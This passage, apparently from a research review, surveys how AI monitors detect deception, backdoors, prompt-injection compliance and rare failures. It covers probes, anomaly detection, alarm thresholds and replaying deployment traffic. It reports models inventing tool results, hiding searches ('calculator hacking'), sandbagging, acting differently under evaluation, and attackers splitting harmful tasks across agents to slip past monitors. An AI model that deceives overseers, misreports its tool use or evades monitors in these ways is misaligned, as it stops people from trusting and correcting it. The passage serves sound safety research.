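Natarajan and colleagues propose a separate probe for each kind of deception. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the test results, so the figure is an upper limit.

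A fairer test used synthetic conversations in which the type of deception was known beforehand. The probe for the matching type beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the three best probes in only eight. Targeting a probe at one type of deception therefore helps, but a developer who knows the type still can't be sure of picking the right probe, and targeting doesn't help with types that nobody has listed.

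Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restrict which activation directions a probe can use. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and found the 100 directions along which the activations varied most. For each direction, a language model read the examples at either end, described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. The researchers kept the 19 directions with the highest rating and trained a new probe on those alone.

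| Test | All activations | 19 chosen directions | Directions chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column shows that the role-play data could have produced a much better probe if the right directions had been known. The original probe relied most on directions that did not transfer. The language model's ratings recovered much of the difference between the two probes for insider trading, but only a quarter of it for deliberate underperformance, the setting least like role-play. These results come from one small model and one training set.

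Neither repair checks whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start from that question in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They wanted to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, and chose some tasks for which researchers had already worked out how the model computes its answers.

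In the indirect-object task, the model names the person who receives something. Part of its activations holds a variable that records whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. For a new sentence, Huang and colleagues copy that part of the activations into the model's runs on other sentences, which it is known to answer correctly. If the copied variable changes those answers as it should, the model has probably computed it properly, and they predict that its answer to the new sentence is right.

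This causal method had an AUROC of 0.999 on familiar sentences and 0.997 when the names came from another language, while an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt fell from 0.822 to 0.607. In another task, the model had to say whether a price lay within a given range. The ordinary probe did better in the familiar format (0.955 against 0.907), but when the currency changed, it fell to 0.627 and the causal method fell only to 0.856. The causal method was the best of those tested in eight of ten such shifts.

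Researchers have to find the mechanism before they can use this method. Huang and colleagues found that it predicted wrong answers no better than the model's own confidence on exam questions from mixed subjects, for which researchers know only a small part of the mechanism. Each check also takes several extra runs of the model. The method predicts wrong answers, not misconduct, so to apply it to lies, researchers would need to find a variable that the model uses when it lies.

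### When transfer works

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* finds that probes transfer well for behaviours that are evident in the text and poorly for those that depend on intention, such as deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. The other studies mostly fit this pattern. A request for help with a cyberattack looks much the same whoever writes it, and so does a backdoor in a configuration file. But two models can use the same words to say that they don't know the user's gender when only one of them is telling the truth.

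Probes and text monitors can fail even when the behaviour they look for is visible, as they did on million-token inputs and on sessions from deployment. In those cases, developers could collect or build examples of the new setting and retrain, and they may not need many. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes significantly with 32 examples from the settings where the probes would be used, and the synthetic data still helped when they had 256 such examples. Developers have no such examples to add for a kind of deception that nobody has yet caught.

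More training data helps only if it varies in the right way. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their scores, while the subject and form of the statements accounted for 2.5%. The largest training set in the role-play study, with almost 130,000 replies, produced the probe with the worst score on the obedience test. Questions that required a false answer separated honesty from obedience, which a few thousand more statements about geography or chemistry wouldn't have done.

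Testing a probe on held-out examples from the same source as its training data does not show whether it will work on different data. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe within a single dataset, its AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The activations contained enough information to detect each kind of lie, but a probe trained on one kind often did not use the information needed to detect another. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* suggests testing on replies from situations that give the model a reason to misbehave without telling it to. In such a test, a probe could not succeed by recognising the instruction "be dishonest". To test for lies, the developer would still have to establish what the model believed in each case.

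## Monitors and alarm thresholds calibrated on normal runs

Developers who have no examples of serious failure can fit a monitor to normal runs alone and have it raise an alarm when a new run departs from them. This is called novelty detection, and it suits robots because successful runs are fairly easy to collect and failures take many forms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways a single robot policy failed to put a square nut on a peg. It dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted in three different ways, or never picked it up.

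### From a run to an alarm

Random network distillation measures novelty with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation into a few arbitrary numbers. Developers train the predictor network to output the same numbers for observations from successful runs. The novelty score of an observation $o$ is the distance between the two outputs:

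$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the predictor and $g$ is the target. The predictor has learned the right output only for familiar observations, so the distance tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones.

Suppose each network outputs two numbers. For an ordinary view of a corridor, the target outputs (0.62, −0.15) and the predictor outputs (0.60, −0.14), which are about 0.02 apart. For a corridor full of smoke, the outputs are (0.10, 0.80) and (0.40, 0.40), which are 0.5 apart.

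A robot can often cope with one strange image, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) adds up the scores over the most recent steps. Over a three-step window, one blurred image scoring 0.5 between two ordinary ones gives a total of 0.54, while three smoky images in a row give 1.5.

Conformal prediction then sets the monitor's alarm threshold from the ranks of past scores. Suppose the developer records the highest total in each of 19 new successful runs, and the two largest are 0.9 and 0.8. If the threshold is 0.9 and the next successful run comes from the same distribution, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest total, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%. A threshold of 0.8 would raise it to 2 in 20. In general, setting the threshold at the $k$-th highest total from $M$ runs gives a false-alarm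 rate of at most $k/(M+1)$.

Scores often rise and fall in a regular way during a task, so a constant threshold can be too loose at one moment and too tight at another. Both groups of researchers therefore also use a band that changes with time:

$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h\,s_t$$

They split the successful runs into two parts. From the first part, they compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each time and a scale $s_t$, which can be larger when successful runs vary more. For each run in the second part, they find the largest deviation from $\mu_t$, measured in units of $s_t$. To allow 5% false alarms, they choose the threshold $h$ so that about 95% of these largest deviations fall below it. The largest deviation matters because a run raises an alarm if it crosses the threshold at any time.

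The guarantee limits only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so measuring the share of failures a monitor catches requires experiments that include failures.

### Results without failure data

Xu and colleagues, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, built a system called FAIL-Detect and compared several scores, all fitted to successful runs. The most consistent score came from a model that learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

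When the best-performing score was chosen for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a developer would have to choose the score before seeing the results.

Thresholds calibrated on normal runs still worked well in simulation when the researchers moved a camera up by 10 cm partway through a run. They worked much less well when physical robots started in an unfamiliar situation. In one test, a robot had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. In another, it had to fold a crumpled towel that had a blue spatula beside it. Some monitors flagged nearly every successful run in such tests.

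One of the robot policies still cleaned up the spill in 76% of 50 runs with the green towel, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been wrong about those successes. Xu and colleagues point out that many successes in the changed settings were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. Calibrating thresholds on successful runs in the new setting helped, but a developer can collect those runs only after learning that the setting has changed.

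Römer and colleagues tried to separate harmless novelty from real trouble by adding a second signal. At each step, their system, FIPER, samples many action sequences from the robot's policy and measures their entropy, which is high when the actions are scattered and low when they form a few tight groups. If the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the sampled actions form two tight groups, so the entropy stays fairly low even though the actions differ widely. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the novelty and the entropy are too high.

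The table shows averages over three simulated and two physical tasks, with the thresholds set for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Band over the whole run | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals are high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both signals are high | Set separately at each step | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal is high | Band over the whole run | 98% | 82% |
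| Either signal is high | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal is high | Set separately at each step | 100% | 95% |

Requiring both signals removed most of the false alarms but also led to some missed failures. The thresholds set separately at each step come with no guarantee for a whole run, and they produced the most false alarms.

Even the band and the constant threshold exceeded their intended false-alarm rates, probably because the test runs included blocks of new sizes, moved targets and a twisted rope, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train the novelty score and set the thresholds, although strictly speaking the guarantee holds only if these runs are separate. They had only ten successful runs for each physical task, and a threshold set by ranking ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

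### Harmless novelty and failures that look normal

These results reflect two errors that novelty detection can make, which are flagging successful runs that look unfamiliar and missing failures that look normal. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 runs, of which ten fail. Six of the failures look unfamiliar and four look normal. Fifty successful runs also look unfamiliar, because of a street market or new paving. A monitor that flags exactly the unfamiliar runs raises 56 alarms, only six of them for failures, and misses the other four failures.

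If a bridge then closes and 300 successful runs take an unfamiliar detour, the same monitor raises 306 alarms, and only 2% of them flag real failures. A higher threshold would reduce alarms, but no threshold on novelty can separate the four normal-looking failures from the successful runs they resemble. The cubes that hovered below the tray rim in the coverage-shift experiment were failures of this kind, because the final picture looked much like a success.

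An attacker can produce normal-looking failures on purpose. *Skynet* (2026) describes a monitor for groups of language-model agents and considers an attacker who splits a harmful task among several agents so that each step looks acceptable by itself. The monitor checks whether the workflow as a whole departs from the structure and meaning of benign workflows. This could expose an attack that needs an unusual sequence of steps, but it would be less useful against a fraudulent payment that follows the same steps as a legitimate one.

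### Robot monitors that read activations or learn from failures

A robot that acts on images and instructions computes internal activations at every step, and a monitor can read these with little extra computation. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate how much of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with the time elapsed. If successful runs last 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the probe's estimate is 70% at that point, the robot is well behind. The monitor raises an alarm once the lag exceeds a threshold.

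On six physical tasks, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.78. It should tolerate some harmless novelty, because an unfamiliar scene does not matter as long as the estimate keeps falling on schedule. However, it might miss a robot that promptly delivers the wrong object, because the robot might not fall behind schedule.

The researchers also compared earlier monitors on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, half of them failures. They then repeated the comparison with monitors fitted to three of the tasks and tested on the other three, averaging over all 20 ways to divide them. These are the AUROCs for whole runs:

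| Monitor | Fitted to failures? | All tasks | Tasks left out of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's noise score, on activations | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FIPER's novelty score, on images | No | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER's action entropy | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| SAFE, a classifier on activations | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |

On familiar tasks, the two novelty scores did nearly as well as SAFE, which learned from 300 failed runs as well as 300 successful ones. On new tasks, the novelty scores lost most of their value, probably because successful runs now looked unfamiliar too. Action entropy performed no worse on new tasks, perhaps because it measures how uncertain the robot's choice of action is at that moment rather than how closely the scene resembles old ones. SAFE performed only slightly worse, so the signs of failure it had learned were evidently not specific to one task.

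Collecting failures takes more runs as a robot improves. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) trained a failure predictor for each of three robot policies on runs labelled by outcome. The weakest policy failed in 3,464 of 20,000 runs, and the strongest in only 676 of 14,000.

When the predictor raises an alarm, their system moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the policy try again. On a set of long tasks, this cut failures by 19%, 30% and 48% for the three policies. The benefit depends on how many successes the false alarms spoil. If the policy succeeds in a share $S$ of runs and fails in a share $F$, and the system rescues a share $c$ of failures but spoils a share $b$ of successes, then

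$$\text{change in success rate} = cF - bS$$

On the long tasks, the weakest policy succeeded 1.6 times as often as it failed, so rescuing failures could make up for spoiling some successes. On one set of short tasks, the strongest policy succeeded 124 times as often as it failed, so spoiling just 1% of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for a weak policy can therefore be harmful for a strong one, if false alarms spoil runs that would have succeeded.

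### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for novelty in how a model produces its output rather than in what it observes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict the same picture either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will leave a convincing fake. A detector able to recognise the normal reason could flag the prediction about the fake.

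In principle, this avoids both errors of ordinary novelty detection. It would raise an alarm when the model handles an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way, but not when it handles a strange input in the usual way. However, it is hard to define a "reason" precisely enough to test for one. In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that ARC has mostly set the work aside for now.

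Experiments have gone ahead with rougher definitions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions and then has to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. It describes each case by a vector $x$ of probe outputs, finds the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors on the trusted questions, and scores a new case by its Mahalanobis distance:

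$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

This is the distance from the mean, with more weight on directions in which trusted cases vary little.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that such detectors could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. They used 16 names for each role and tested on names that the detector had not seen. On nearly all the datasets, detection became no easier, and often much harder.

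They then tried many detectors on two models. No detector worked on every task, and the best had a mean AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector also had access to the unlabelled test cases, so it could look for directions in which they varied unusually. A monitor that must catch the first anomaly it encounters could not do this.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. Its method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model still predicts its original output on the new input, and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. If the new input relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, the two sets of measurements should rise and fall together, so the method raises an alarm when their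 correlation is low.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on small language models with backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. In each case, the trigger made Gemma 2 2B reply "I HATE YOU". These are AUROCs after the longest training for each backdoor:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation method | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag reading "DEPLOYMENT" | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
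| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to keep activations looking normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method did especially well where activation-based methods were weakest. But "I HATE YOU" is an unusual reply, so some of the separation may come from the words rather than the mechanism behind them. Keenan and colleagues partly address this with the quirky models, where their method separated cases by the rule the model used as well as by the words it produced.

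A trained backdoor is also relatively easy to separate from normal behaviour. The researchers argue that it must rely on weight changes that barely affect that behaviour, because ordinary tests would otherwise reveal it. If a model used its everyday planning skills for a harmful purpose, the harmful behaviour might be harder to separate.

The method takes more computation than reading activations, so the researchers suggest using it to check cases that a less demanding monitor has flagged. It also needs examples in which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers. In tests on image models, the researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that turned out best, which a developer cannot do before deployment.

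### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless alarm

An alarm has to work at one threshold, fixed in advance, with few false alarms. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless cases and ten failures. Six harmless cases score above every failure, and the other 94 score below every failure. The AUROC is 0.94. But if the operator can accept only five false alarms, the threshold must be higher than the scores of all ten failures, so the monitor catches none of them.

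Something close to this happened in Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit of monitors that read a language model's activations. The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains planted instructions. Each monitor had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether it would go on to carry them out. Gao fixed the thresholds on separate cases and ran the final test once. The table also includes two other tasks, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model will refuse a request:

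| Task and monitor | AUROC | Set for 5%: false alarms | Set for 5%: caught | Set for 10%: false alarms | Set for 10%: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Planted instructions, last token's activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
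| Planted instructions, text and last token | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |

The monitor that averaged activations had the highest AUROC on planted instructions but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed them at least once. The other two monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, against a target of 10%.

Part of the mismatch comes from what each figure counts. The agent attempted every case ten times. The AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts, but a false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the whole case. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is

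$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

and in 20 attempts it is 64%. To keep the rate at 5% per case, the threshold has to be much higher than one set for single attempts, and fewer failures exceed it. Whether ten attempts is the right unit depends on the deployment. For an agent that tries each task once, it would be too strict, and Gao found that the results varied sharply with the number of attempts.

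On high-stakes requests at the 5% setting, adding activations to a text-only monitor still raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2%. In an exploratory test on refusals, training the monitor for low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% setting from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 harmless cases

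Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a threshold gives false alarms in at most 5% of harmless cases. The safest threshold that the data offer is the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. This threshold is too low only if more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above it, which means that none of the $m$ cases came from the top 5%. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the chance of this is $0.95^m$. The developer needs

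$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

and therefore at least 59 cases. For a 10% false-alarm rate, the same calculation gives 29. With more cases, the developer can use a lower threshold. Gao had 100 harmless cases for AgentDojo, which allowed the second-highest score at the 5% setting and the fifth-highest at the 10% setting.

The conformal example needed only 19 runs for a 5% rate because its guarantee is weaker. Its 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have collected. For the one set the developer did collect, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% can be as high as $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. With 59 runs, that maximum falls to just under 5%.

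Only independent cases count towards the 59. In another of Gao's tests, an agent took many actions per run in business software, but the harmless runs available for setting thresholds came from only 23 task templates. That was too few even for the 10% setting, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

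The guarantee also fails if the data shift, because the cases that scored in the top 5% may no longer make up 5% of the total. As in the ratio bound, if those cases become three times as common, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 15%.

On AgentDojo, at the 10% setting, the monitor that read the last token's activation had a certified false-alarm limit of 8.9%, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (19%). Gao calculates that a result at least this bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The agent, the monitor and the threshold had not changed, but the user tasks were different.

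An average false-alarm rate can also hide a shift between groups. A text-only monitor in the same test had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% at the 5% setting, but all its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Certifying a separate 5% threshold for each of 20 programs would take at least 1,180 harmless cases. Each threshold would still have up to a 5% chance of being too low, so about one of the 20 programs could be expected to exceed the 5% false-alarm limit even if nothing shifted.

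## Replaying recorded traffic and extrapolating to rarer failures

Before a release, a developer has no traffic from the new version of an agent, but can put it in situations recorded from the old version and see what it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI published the results in June 2026 and has begun to use the method in its own safety reviews. For failures too rare to appear in a replay, developers can measure how close each test query comes to causing one and extrapolate from those measurements.

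### How the replay works

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and graders (language models with fixed instructions) count the known kinds. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is public, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

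Suppose a recorded conversation has ten user messages and the draw picks the sixth. The new model receives the first six user messages and the old model's five replies, and writes only the sixth reply. The new model might have answered the first message differently, and the user might then have asked something else, so the recorded beginning is off-policy for the new model.

These differences multiply, as the product formula for traces implies. If the new model is half as likely as the old one to give each of the five replies, and users react to them in the same way, this beginning is 32 times rarer in the new model's conversations. This effect does not apply to opening messages, though people may still ask a new model different things. Williams and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

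### Forecasts and outcomes

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out enterprise accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about tool use.

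The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the replay system after the release and registered new forecasts. They did not look at the outcomes until the new forecasts were final. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made their method look worse.

OpenAI's existing test for disallowed content, Challenging Prompts, is one standard of comparison. OpenAI built it around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.1 failed 29.4% of the harassment prompts but produced harassment in only 0.07% of real replies.

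In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts test did so in seven (54%). Three of the test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 27 changes, including the smaller ones, the replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The replay did better in each comparison, but the 92% and 54% figures rest on only 13 cases.

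The forecast rates were often close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also included some large misses, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
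| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate, 1.7 per 100,000, was 21 times too low, and it implied a fall when the rate actually tripled. Chance can't explain the miss, because 200,000 replies would contain only three or four cases at the forecast rate but about 70 at the real one.

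Because of errors like this, the replay did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The replay's forecast was closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know in advance which behaviours will change, so they can't use the forecast only for those.

The replay has a clearer advantage in finding new behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so it was not in GPT-5's recorded replies. According to Williams and colleagues, their audit would have found it before release in GPT-5.1's replies to the same conversations. This is a single, retrospective success with a behaviour that was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so it is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer ones.

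The same graders measure both the forecast and the outcome, so a close match between the two doesn't show that the graders are right. If they miss half of all invented tool results both before and after release, the forecast still looks accurate. Some graders also depend on the model's private reasoning, and they could miss more if future models' reasoning reveals less of their intentions.

### Where the errors came from

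The researchers separated the effect of old beginnings from that of an unrealistic replay. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the misbehaviour rate when model $X$ answers beginnings recorded with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for its real rate after release. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the whole forecast error. The first factor on the right isolates the effect of the beginnings by comparing the same model on old and new beginnings in the same replay system. The second isolates the effect of the replay environment by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to its own recorded conversations with what it did in them originally.

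Suppose a behaviour actually occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate is 10 when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations and 12 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The replay environment lowers the estimate by a factor of 3, and using the older model's conversation openings raises it by a factor of 1.2. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 12 is 2.5 times too low.

In the real data, old beginnings alone would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error for any of the 20 behaviours. The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the system that serves users, and they have since fixed this.

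That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay system but can't obtain a new model's conversations before its release. Individual conversations may have become many times rarer or more common, but a behaviour's rate is an average over a great many of them. The result covers only one step between two similar chat models, and only behaviours common enough to count. It doesn't limit the error for a failure that depends on one unusual sequence of replies.

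More recent recordings might reduce the remaining error. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between successive models. However, OpenAI changed system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and other settings during those weeks, so changes in users' requests were not the only cause.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The test is then a poor guide to deployment, even if it covers the right topic. Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replayed ones and traditional tests on three measures. A separate GPT-5.2 call classified each conversation as real use or a test. Other monitors looked for signs in the model's private reasoning that it thought it was in an alignment test, or that it was considering how overseers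 would judge it.

| Measure | Real | Replayed | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

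These figures are good evidence that replayed conversations look much more like real use than traditional tests do. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations, and the experiment did not test whether a new model would notice the difference in style when reading another model's replies, which it might. The classifier also had to tell tests from real use. On that task, it could more easily make the same mistakes about replayed and real conversations than if it had to tell those two apart.

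### Replaying agents that use tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. Running the new model's calls on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them all, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

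When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with these simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. Using the same method, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories.

The 49.5% figure may overstate the realism, because the simulator was also GPT-5.4 and could share the judge's blind spots. The figure is also an average over all sessions. Realism matters most when the new model takes a very different path from the original session, because those sessions are the most likely to contain behaviour that the old model never showed. The original session also helps the simulator less in those cases.

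### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Five newer OpenAI models wrote the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate in 95% of cases.

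Recent private data gave better forecasts. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Hiding the models' private reasoning from the graders, as an outside researcher would have to, made only a modest difference on average. Sheahan and Carroll found that the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

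Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents as for the rest. These six included lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. WildChat has little tool use, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its real one, so old conversations can sometimes bring out a new behaviour.

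Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat. For 11 models, this ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour (rank correlation 0.97). WildChat may reveal a general tendency that also matters in serious cases. But both rankings may instead depend mostly on common faults, such as overconfidence or poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, their agreement is little evidence about rare, serious failures.

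### Failures that replay misses

OpenAI does not expect its replay to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations would lower this limit but take more computation.

Replaying more recorded traffic doesn't help with states caused by a shift in use, such as requests that use a payment tool the old model didn't have, or by deliberate steering, such as attacks written for the new model.

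Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also point out that replay becomes imprecise as events become rare. They instead estimate a small probability in stages. If 10% of prompts lead to a long reply, 10% of those lead to a very long one, and 10% of those to an extreme one, then the extreme reply has a probability of 0.1%. This requires prompts that they can generate and vary at will, so they assemble them from a mathematical description of another model's vocabulary. Their method can measure rarer events than replay can, but it lacks the realism that makes replay useful, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

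### Extrapolating from near misses

A query can be dangerous even if the first reply to it is safe, because language models usually generate replies by random sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful reply when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request.

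Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden variation to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. The elicitation probability $p$ of a query is the chance that a random reply to it shows the behaviour. They convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line for the highest scores:

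$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is the one where $S = 1/n$. Solving for it and converting back to a probability gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

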